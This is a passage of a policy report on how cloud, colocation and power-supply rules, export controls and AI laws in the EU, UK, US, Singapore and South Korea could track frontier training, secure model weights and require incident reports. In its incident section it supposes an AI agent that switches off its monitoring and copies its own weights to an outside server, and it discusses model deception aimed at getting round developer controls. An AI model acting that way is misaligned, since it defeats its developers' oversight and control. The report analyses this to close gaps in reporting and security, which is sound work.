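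The same technology could let customers prove things about their work without revealing the rest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job. If the receipts account for the whole capacity of a data centre, and none of the jobs was part of a large training run, the owner has shown that no such run took place there. The design is still at an early stage. Repeated calculations would complicate it, because they make the chips perform more operations than the declared jobs strictly need, and an undeclared job could also explain the excess. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler alternative, which is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that they cannot work together on one large model.

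### Who can observe what

| | Cloud company | Colocation operator | Power supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | Chips, hours, network traffic and power for each customer | Floor space and power for each tenant | Power for the whole site, usually every 15 minutes or every hour |
| Estimate of computing | Within a factor of about three | A rough upper limit | Only whether a large cluster could be there |
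| Evidence of training | Chip sensors, network traffic and power rhythm | Power rhythm, if it installs a fast enough meter | None at these intervals |

A cloud company has the best view, except on bare metal, where it has to rely more on network traffic and power.

A colocation operator may know only how much power a tenant draws. On Parshall's assumptions, a B200 server draws about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so the cluster of 20,000 chips would need about 29 megawatts before cooling. About 29,000 H100s would draw the same power but do a little under two-thirds as much computing. A hall full of ordinary servers might also draw 29 megawatts. The operator could reduce the uncertainty by requiring tenants to declare their equipment.

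Parshall examines what a power supplier could learn from its customers' electricity use. About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States record usage every 15 minutes or hour. With cooling, even 16 H100s use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They run day and night, whereas most businesses use less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as constant as a training cluster's. A supplier could therefore give a regulator a list of sites worth visiting, but the regulator would have to inspect them to find out what they were computing.

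Power data is especially useful for in-house data centres. The owner would control the chips' sensors, so a regulator would have more reason to trust a power meter it had installed itself.

### Customer confidentiality

Heim and colleagues reject letting providers read customers' code and data. Figures for computing, power and traffic reveal much less, but they are still commercially sensitive. A rival that knew how many chips a developer was using, and when it had started using them, could guess the size of its next model and roughly when it would be ready. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so some AI developers rent computing from competitors. Those companies already have the billing records, but a duty to classify workloads would give them a reason to study their customers' activity more closely. A law could require them to keep the results from staff who work on the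 companies' own models.

Detailed measurements can also reveal more than an inspector needs. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover models' weights and reconstruct users' text. An inspector's recordings could therefore be worth stealing. But classification does not require so much detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's program worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements, and Rahman and Tajdari's needs only one set of readings a second.

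Electricity records raise different privacy concerns, because suppliers have them for every home. Sacramento's public utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts, to help them find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued. A search for frontier clusters could start at 10 megawatts, more than 2,000 times the Sacramento level, so it would not involve households. Parshall adds that American courts protect businesses from searches less than they protect homes.

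Foreign customers may worry more about the government that receives the reports. Heim and colleagues point out that both American and Chinese law can force companies to help intelligence agencies. In 2022, for example, the US government ordered Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. European privacy law would do little to stop reports on AI developers, since it protects individuals and places fewer limits on data about companies.

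The proposed reports differ in how much they would disclose. Avellar and Grunewald would have providers report each large customer's total, even without any suspicion. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could check for violations themselves and report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect one. This protects confidentiality better but depends heavily on the provider's diligence. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the customer with 20,000 chips would pay about $86 million for 90 days, and a provider might be slow to suspect a customer of that size.

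A regulator could reduce this risk without receiving much more information. Providers could report the name of any customer whose computing use passed a high threshold, give an estimated range for that use, and keep the detailed measurements in case of an investigation. The regulator could then compare the range with what the customer had reported about its own models, and ask for the measurements only if the two did not match.

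## Which frontier training runs would these rules reach?

Nearly every site large enough for frontier training exceeds the size thresholds in these laws. A training run is more likely to fall outside them because the developer owns the data centre, because a rule covers only companies from certain countries, or because the machines are in the United States, where few binding duties exist yet. Laws that regulate AI developers directly cover most of these cases, but they rely on developers to count how much computing they use.

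### The thresholds in chips and training time

The regimes measure size in megawatts, revenue or chip speed. The table below converts their thresholds into a number of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest, and the time those chips would need for training runs of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100-megawatt data centre, or 400 per megawatt, and gives each a peak speed of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, a 10-megawatt site with 4,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 41 days:

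10²⁶ ÷ (4,000 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.6 million seconds

| Threshold | Where it applies | Rubin chips | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | UK bill, sites that serve others | 400 | 41 | 410 |
| 3 megawatts | Singapore's energy licence | 1,200 | 14 | 140 |
| 10 megawatts | UK bill, in-house sites; Singapore's security licence | 4,000 | 4 | 41 |
| S$100 million a year | Singapore's security licence, cloud companies | 900 | 18 | 180 |
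| 12,000,000 TPP | US section 744.24 | 86 | 190 | 1,900 |

The revenue row is the least certain. It assumes that one customer pays US$10 per chip per hour all year, and it uses the conversion of S$100 million to US$79 million from W.Media's *Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces licensing requirements* (2026). The power rows would change slightly if Nvidia's 100 megawatts includes cooling, because the legal thresholds count only the computing equipment. A megawatt would then power somewhat more than 400 chips.

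Numerical precision matters more. Rubin chips are about 4.4 times slower with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that used 16-bit numbers throughout training would need 18 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at a 10-megawatt site, and 180 days to reach 10²⁶.

The older H100 provides a check on the last row. Its TPP is about 15,800, so about 760 chips add up to 12,000,000 TPP. Using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, these chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The Rubin chips in the table take half as long because they use 8-bit numbers.

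To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even with 8-bit numbers, a Chinese developer training abroad would need a cluster about 21 times the threshold in section 744.24. It therefore could not complete a frontier run on a cluster small enough to avoid the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is also meant to prevent the running of advanced models. Running them takes far fewer chips than training them, which helps explain why the threshold is so low.

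### Frontier sites are far above the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late November 2026, it estimated that the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, was second with 1,037 megawatts, and Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene was third with 824. Colossus 2 is about 125 times as large as the 10-megawatt threshold and about 31 times as large as South Korea's 40-megawatt threshold for disaster planning.

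According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would not bring any of these sites near a threshold.

Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. If SpaceX used all of it for one training run, with 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day. But companies usually divide such sites among many jobs and customers.

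A developer could still train a powerful model at a smaller site that some of the rules don't cover. For example, a developer in Britain that built a 9-megawatt data centre for its own use and filled it with 3,600 Rubin chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 46 days without coming under the UK bill. The 100,000-chip run in the first example, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 160 days there. Those runs would be small compared with what the largest sites can do, but a government worried about a particular capability might want to know about them.

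### Who owns the machines

Ownership matters because several of the laws treat in-house data centres differently. The table gives median estimates of the computing capacity that the leading developers used for research, training and serving users in December 2025. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the supplier information comes from its *AI Chip Owners* and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

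| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX's |

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about 48 percent of this total and rented nearly all of their share. The other three mostly used machines owned by their own company or its parent. So for roughly half of the computing at the leading developers, an independent company holds the billing records. The exact share is uncertain, partly because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

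Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A regulator could therefore reach most of that capacity through five companies, although two of them, Google and Meta, are also leading developers.

### Three kinds of arrangement

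A developer can train in its own data centre, rent from a cloud company, or be the sole tenant of a site built for it. The next table shows how each rule would apply to these arrangements if the site were in the relevant country and large enough for frontier training. The American reporting rule is not final, so its row follows the 2024 proposal.

| Regime | Own data centre | Rented from a cloud company | Sole tenant |
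|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Only if the company also sells a listed service | Yes, through the provider | Yes, if the owner supplies power and cooling |
| UK bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US: CIRCIA | Probably, through the developer | Yes, through the provider and probably the developer | Yes, through the owner and probably the developer |
| Singapore: security licence | No | Usually, through the building's operator | Doubtful |
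| Singapore: energy licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea: Network Act | Only with an online service and enough sales and users | Yes | Yes, through the site's operator |
| US: section 744.24 | No | Only for customers from listed countries | Only for tenants from listed countries |

SpaceX's Colossus 2 shows how easily a site can move from the first column to the second. In its stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX said it was training its Grok 5 model there. It had also agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic capacity at Colossus 2 and an older site for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

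Suppose Colossus 2 were in Singapore. While SpaceX used it only to train its own models, the site would need no security licence. If SpaceX rented part of the site to Anthropic, SpaceX would be selling cloud computing to an unrelated company, and the site could need a licence if it passed the impact test. If Anthropic later left, the rules might no longer cover the site, even if all the chips were still there.

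In the EU, whether the rules reach a company's in-house data centres depends on what other services it offers. NIS2 covers Google for its cloud services, and perhaps SpaceXAI for the access it sells to its models. Meta has no cloud division, but NIS2 also lists social networks, so Meta's training clusters plausibly come under it too. The gap for in-house data centres is therefore most serious for a developer that sells nothing and keeps its models to itself. Outsiders would also have the fewest other ways to learn about such a developer.

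When a developer rents compute, several companies may be involved. measuredai's *Neoclouds* reports that CoreWeave leases essentially all of the 49 data centres it delivers its services from. Fluidstack, a smaller GPU rental company, operates five American sites with about 1.4 gigawatts of contracted capacity and owns none of the buildings. Google has guaranteed Fluidstack's lease payments at all five. A government that wanted records of the chips and hours used would have to ask the rental company, not the landlord.

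Sole tenants are harder to classify. Amazon reportedly built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the site's only or main user. Because Amazon owns the chips, it is still a cloud company with one very large customer. But developers also take long leases on buildings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, lists a twenty-year Anthropic lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

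If a tenant in such a building brought its own chips, the owner would be a colocation operator covered by NIS2. If the tenant also ran the power and cooling, the owner might be just a landlord, and the tenant could then argue that its data centre was in-house and therefore outside NIS2. Two sites with the same chips doing the same work could therefore have different duties depending on who ran the power and cooling.

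The UK bill largely avoids this problem. TLT's *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) explains that the 10-megawatt threshold applies to sites run exclusively for their owner's IT needs. A tenant is not the owner, so a leased site would probably face the 1-megawatt threshold instead. A frontier site would exceed both thresholds, so the law would apply either way.

Section 744.24 applies based on the location of the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, regardless of these distinctions. It does not apply to a Chinese developer that runs its own data centre in Malaysia, because no provider is renting to it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that older rules already require a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the listed countries. In all three arrangements, American export law therefore covers a Chinese developer's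 run on advanced American chips abroad, but not an American developer's.

### Most of the largest sites are in the United States

The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest are all in the United States, as are most of the other large ones, with 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The foreign sites include two in Malaysia run by the company DayOne.

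The database covered only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Developers rarely disclose where they train a particular model, so a large site is only evidence of where frontier training could take place. Still, the concentration is strong enough to limit which frontier training runs binding duties in the EU, the UK, Singapore and South Korea can reach.

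A developer can also train a model in Texas and serve European users from Frankfurt. NIS2 would then cover the Frankfurt cluster, but the EU would learn nothing about the training run from its infrastructure rules. Stricter duties in Europe could encourage developers to split their work this way.

### Laws that apply to the developer

Four laws avoid these problems by regulating the developer. They do not require a government to designate a data centre, and they do not depend on who owns the machines or where they are.

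The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Act applies to models put on the EU market, wherever they were trained. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the same category because of its capabilities or reach.

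The other three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines it with criteria on how advanced a system is and how much risk it poses. California's SB 53, in force since the same month, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and applies to developers once they begin such a run. Its fuller duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

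The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it could also exclude a well-funded start-up. At the assumed price of $10 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Rubin chips would cost about $40 million:

4,000 chips × 41.3 days × 24 hours × $10 ≈ $40 million

Investors could pay for that before the company had sold anything. The company would then have only the lighter duties in California and none of the duties that New York reserves for large developers.

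### What a provider's report would add

Developers know how much computing their models used, and these laws leave the counting to them. A provider's report could expose a developer that had not declared a run. The customer in the earlier example, which rented 20,000 B200 chips for 90 days, would have done between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the EU threshold. If that customer had told the Commission nothing, officials would have good reason to ask what it had used the chips for.

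The same estimate would be less useful in California, because its lower end is right at the 10²⁶ threshold. A provider also sees only the work on its own machines. If a developer fine-tunes someone else's model, SB 53 counts the compute used for both the original training and the fine-tuning, but the provider that supplied compute for the fine-tuning may have no record of the original training.

Totals are even less informative for the largest customers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough capacity to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 hours, assuming 8-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation. According to Epoch AI, it split its computing in 2025 about equally between serving users and R&D. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator could therefore guess that OpenAI had passed 10²⁶ FLOP without a report. To be useful, reports on such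 customers would have to describe individual jobs, including how many chips worked together and for how long.

Reports of customers' compute totals would help most with developers that a government does not already know about. They could also cover models that never reach the market, which may fall outside the EU AI Act. They would add little when Google, Meta or SpaceX trains on its own machines, because no independent company would be reporting.

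### Why fixed thresholds drift

A fixed power threshold permits more computing with each generation of chips. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment, so 10 megawatts can supply about 6,900 of them. Using 16-bit numbers, those chips would take about 420 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The same power now supplies 4,000 Rubin chips, which could reach that total in 41 days using 8-bit numbers. The newer chips account for about a fivefold speedup, and the switch to 8-bit numbers doubles it.

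The TPP threshold measures speed directly, so it does not drift this way. But it becomes broader as chips get faster, because fewer are needed to exceed it. The threshold was equivalent to 760 H100s, but 86 Rubin chips now exceed it. Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72, so two racks would put a data centre over the limit if it used them for customers with Chinese parent companies. As ordinary businesses buy newer chips, more of them will therefore need checks or licences. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold among the main points companies should consider commenting on before the January deadline.

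Changes in hardware don't weaken a fixed FLOP threshold, but better training methods do, because they reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If that amount halved every year, matching the capability of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years, well below the Californian, New York and South Korean thresholds and only just above the European one. A developer could also use more computing to run the finished model, which improves its answers without adding to the training total.

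Falling prices have a similar effect because more companies can afford to cross the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s with 16-bit numbers would cost about $140 million, compared with $40 million on Rubin chips under the assumptions above. A regulator that once had a handful of developers to watch may have dozens.

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. If both trends continued for three years, the largest site would have about 35 times as much computing capacity and 12 times as much power as now. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cover many runs far from the frontier and still miss some models as capable as today's best.

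A threshold has to rise to keep up with the frontier but fall to keep tracking a fixed level of danger, so no single number can do both. The European Commission can amend its figure without a new Act, and British and Singaporean ministers would be able to change their megawatt thresholds through secondary legislation. In California, a state agency can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them.

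## Would the security and reporting duties cover theft or misbehaviour of an AI model?

Infrastructure laws usually require a compute provider to report the theft of model weights if the thieves broke into the provider's own systems. They seldom cover an AI system that breaks its instructions, unless it also damages the provider's service. Other laws require AI developers to report some of these events. A developer that follows the European Union's code of practice reports stolen weights within five days, but California and New York require a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Ordinary security duties require much less than specialists think is needed to stop a national government from stealing weights.

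### Three events at one cluster

Suppose an AI developer rents a cluster from a cloud company, and one of these things happens:

- The cooling fails and the cluster stops for three hours.
- Attackers copy a model's weights from the cloud company's servers and leave everything running.
- An AI agent, a model that uses software to carry out tasks, switches off its monitoring and copies its own weights to a server elsewhere.

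| Law | Who reports to whom | Outage | Stolen weights | AI breaks its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Provider to its national authority | Yes, above the numerical criteria | Yes, if thieves broke into the provider's systems | Only if it harms the provider's service or data |
| UK bill | Provider to its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | Probably | Probably | Only if it affects the provider's systems |
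| US: CIRCIA, as proposed | Provider and large developer to CISA | No, if accidental | Yes, if serious | Unclear |
| Singapore bill | Licensed provider to IMDA | Depends on future rules | Depends on future rules | Unlikely |
| South Korea: Network Act | Provider to the science ministry or KISA | Possibly, as an accident | Yes, after a cyberattack | Unclear |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | No | Yes | Yes, if it copies its weights |
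| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer to a state office | No | Only if someone dies or is injured | Only if it causes serious harm, or deceives its developer dangerously |

Duties under the infrastructure laws depend on what happened to a service or computer system, while those under the American state laws depend mainly on the harm that followed. A theft that interrupts nothing and hurts nobody at first can therefore fall outside both.

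### When thieves copy the weights

Under the European Commission's rules for NIS2, a cloud company must report any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of "data related to the provision of a cloud computing service". Model weights stored on rented machines plausibly count as such data. The rules set no minimum number of affected users, so the theft of one developer's model could trigger this duty.

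The other criteria fit less well. The trade secrets criterion covers only the reporting company's own secrets, and the weights belong to its customer. The malicious intrusion criterion requires a risk of severe operational disruption, which quietly copying the weights does not cause. The financial criterion could apply, because direct losses include compensation to customers. A cloud company that had promised a developer large damages for a leak would easily exceed the €500,000 threshold.

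If the thieves instead log in with a password stolen from one of the developer's engineers, the cloud company's service works as designed, and the company may notice nothing. Even if it found out, it could argue that nobody had compromised its systems. If NIS2 does not cover the developer itself, there may then be no report under the directive. The developer could warn the cloud company, which would have to assess the warning promptly, but NIS2 does not oblige the developer to give one.

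CIRCIA is broader here. It covers unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider, so a large developer and its provider might both have to report the same theft.

### Who is responsible for the weights?

Cloud contracts usually divide security between the provider and the customer. The provider secures the building, the hardware, the network and the software that keeps customers' workloads separate. The customer secures what it runs, including its code, staff accounts and encryption keys. The customer is responsible for more when it rents bare-metal servers, and for more still when it houses its own hardware in a colocation site.

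This leaves the customer largely responsible for protecting the weights. A well-guarded data centre is little help if an engineer keeps a copy on a laptop. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, but expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

NIS2 offers some basis for the security role that Heim and colleagues propose for providers. It requires a provider to take account of its exposure to attack and the social and economic damage an incident could do, so an authority could demand stronger protection for a cluster that holds frontier models. But the provider would need to know that the cluster held the models' weights, and it usually doesn't.

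The developer may have no security duties under infrastructure law, especially if it sells no service. The EU AI Act fills part of this gap by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer that rents its machines can meet the physical infrastructure requirement only through its contract with the provider.

The American state laws are looser. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. New York has a similar rule. Neither state sets a minimum standard, and smaller developers do not need a framework.

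### How much security would stop a state?

Most discussion of this question uses a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Each level is defined by the attackers it should withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs, SL3 against criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 against a leading state that has made stealing the model a top priority. The researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

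The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the most advanced models, requires developers to choose which attackers they will defend against. These must include at least insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, which roughly corresponds to SL3.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes the attackers at SL5 as comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion, with a state's infrastructure behind them. That is 100 times as many people and roughly 1,000 times as much money. The group belongs to a non-profit task force that works with security staff from AI laboratories, governments and colocation companies.

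The table compares some of the draft's measures with what the European Commission expects of providers under NIS2.

| | NIS2 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Firewalls, separate network segments, monitoring for unusual traffic | No connection to outside networks, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights |
| Building | Access control, fire and flood protection | Construction rules based on those for rooms that hold American state secrets, plus shielded racks |
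| Staff | Background checks suited to the job | Five levels of vetting, and two people together for the most sensitive work |
| Software | Tools to prevent or detect unauthorised programs | Only tested and signed code near the weights |
| Chips | Security requirements for suppliers | Data stays encrypted until it is inside the AI chip |

A worked example shows why the limit on outgoing data matters. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and each takes up 8 bits, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. An attacker with a connection of 10 billion bits per second could copy all of them in about 27 minutes:

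1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds

If the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 million bits per second, the same copy would take about 185 days. The developer would have much longer to notice, even if every other defence had failed.

These measures would be hard to apply to an ordinary rented cluster. The draft confines each group of machines with direct access to the weights to a single building and requires larger transfers between buildings to go on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible. A developer also could not serve the public directly from machines with no outside connection. The draft is meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own research, where much of a model's value comes from internal use.

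### Where laboratories and data centres stand

According to the FAR.AI talk, none of the laboratories' current levels are public. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for its most capable model, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. But it said the measures were not designed to stop sophisticated state attackers.

Thiergart and colleagues aim for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. They warn that companies cannot add secure buildings and chips at short notice. Their draft cites OpenAI as expecting to have automated researchers by 2028, so the models that most need SL5 protection could exist before it is ready.

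Some of the missing security measures are outside a developer's control. Thiergart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the computer's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, and that commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks on the chips. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. An infrastructure regulator could help secure buildings and vet staff, but it would need a standard far more specific than "appropriate and proportionate" measures.

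Protecting the weights alone would not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A later report from RAND applies a similar scale to them. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a developer cannot secure them in one place. A state that failed to steal a model might still learn from these insights how to train its own.

### When an AI system breaks its instructions

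NIS2 covers an AI agent's actions only through their effects on systems and data. If an agent runs an unapproved experiment on machines its developer rents, the provider has nothing to report because its service is unharmed. If the agent breaks into the provider's management software or another customer's files, the provider would probably have to report it.

Several criteria require a "suspectedly malicious" act, and it is debatable whether software acting without a human attacker can be malicious. In practice, the provider would see only an intrusion from a customer's account, so it would have good reason to suspect malice and would report the intrusion. Only the developer, which has the agent's logs, could explain what had happened.

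National authorities cannot easily broaden the criteria because the European Commission describes them as exhaustive, but member states may adopt stricter rules. The British government's October amendment on AI cybersecurity incidents could cover more, depending on the detailed rules.

The task force's draft treats an AI system that sabotages research or copies itself as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies would also work against such a system, since a limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or an AI sends it. But the draft currently has no measures specific to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

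### What AI developers must report

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply, and it sets deadlines for a first report once a developer knows its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
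- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights by the model itself or by an unauthorised person
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. In the three-event example, it would report both the theft and the agent that copied itself. A developer that had not signed the code would have more room to argue that it need not report the theft, because the Act itself defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and stolen weights may harm nobody for months.

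California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of four things:

- unauthorised access to weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a loss of control over the model that causes death or bodily injury
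- deception by the model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting to an office in the Department of Financial Services. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

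The injury requirement is a serious weakness. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and kept it for its own use, neither state would require a report. By the time someone was hurt, the thieves might have had the model for years, and investigators would struggle to connect the injury to the theft.

The agent in the example might be reportable for switching off its monitoring, but only if it did so deceptively, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement itself. An agent that openly ignored its instructions would not meet this part of the definition, even if it did the same damage.

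The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which include their own incident duties. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*.

### Would the two sets of reports be joined?

If an AI model were stolen in the EU, the cloud company would report to its national cybersecurity authority and the developer to the AI Office. Each report would contain information missing from the other, because the cloud company knows how the attackers got in and the developer knows what the model can do.

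The European Commission's proposed single entry point for incident reports would not cover reports under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six sets of rules that the entry point would cover, including NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and data-protection law, but not the AI Act.

In March 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that even this limited plan would make reporting more complicated (Council of the EU, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, 2026). Companies already work with national response teams that help them during an attack, and most operate in only one or a few member states. The six governments also warned that a central store of reports from 27 countries would be a valuable target. They proposed common deadlines, forms and definitions, and a website that would tell companies where to report.

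Their point about security is especially strong for reports on AI, which might describe how somebody stole a frontier model. It is a reason not to store the reports in one place, but authorities could still match them. With a shared reference number, the AI Office could ask a national authority for the provider's account when it needed it.

The entry point is not yet law. The member states agreed a common position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

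California and New York can each let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule. CIRCIA may not qualify, because the federal rule has to be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI, and CIRCIA is a general cybersecurity law. New York would also require developers to send it a copy of every federal report at the same time. If no federal rule qualifies, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds its duties to those under other laws, so a developer might have to report one incident to three governments.

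### Does mandatory reporting improve security?

The best evidence on reporting duties comes from breaches of personal data, not from AI models. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6 percent.

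That is a modest benefit, and it may not carry over to AI. A person who hears about a breach can cancel a bank card, but a developer has no similar way to disable stolen weights. Careless companies also face public embarrassment under disclosure laws, whereas California and New York exempt developers' incident reports from their public-records laws. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it removes one reason to spend more on security.

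Companies also need a reason to report. American banks filed few reports on large cash transactions until regulators imposed a heavy penalty. In New York, large developers that fail to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million after that. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these fines. None of these penalties helps if the developer never detects the theft.

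Reports are useful only if the agencies receiving them have enough staff to act on them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code warned in 2025 that the AI Office was understaffed and constantly facing urgent deadlines. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also said that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. CISA, which would receive reports under CIRCIA, has lost about a third of its workforce.

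The code was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties for models with systemic risk, so even a small team could read every report closely. The main use of a report would be to warn other laboratories and providers the same attackers might target next. The state laws are poorly suited to this. California's emergency office may pass reports to other parts of government, but state law requires it to publish only anonymised summaries once a year, starting in January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later. A laboratory that relied on these summaries might not learn about a new method of attack until many months after the first theft.

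## Could a government use these powers to pause or stop a training run?

None of these infrastructure laws expressly lets a government stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. The British bill and Singapore's licensing law come closest. A British minister could probably act if the model threatened computer systems. Singapore could suspend a provider's licence in the public interest, but that would also cut off the provider's other customers. In June 2026, the US government used export controls, not an infrastructure law, to pressure a developer into taking two finished models offline. Governments would need a new law to have dependable power over training. It would work best if it applied to developers and used compute providers as a check on them.

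### A test case

Suppose a developer has rented 20,000 B200 chips in a designated data centre for a 90-day training run. On day 30, an outside evaluator tells the government that the partly trained model can already help someone design a pathogen. The data centre is running normally, and neither the provider nor the developer has broken a law. The government wants to stop the run before the model improves.

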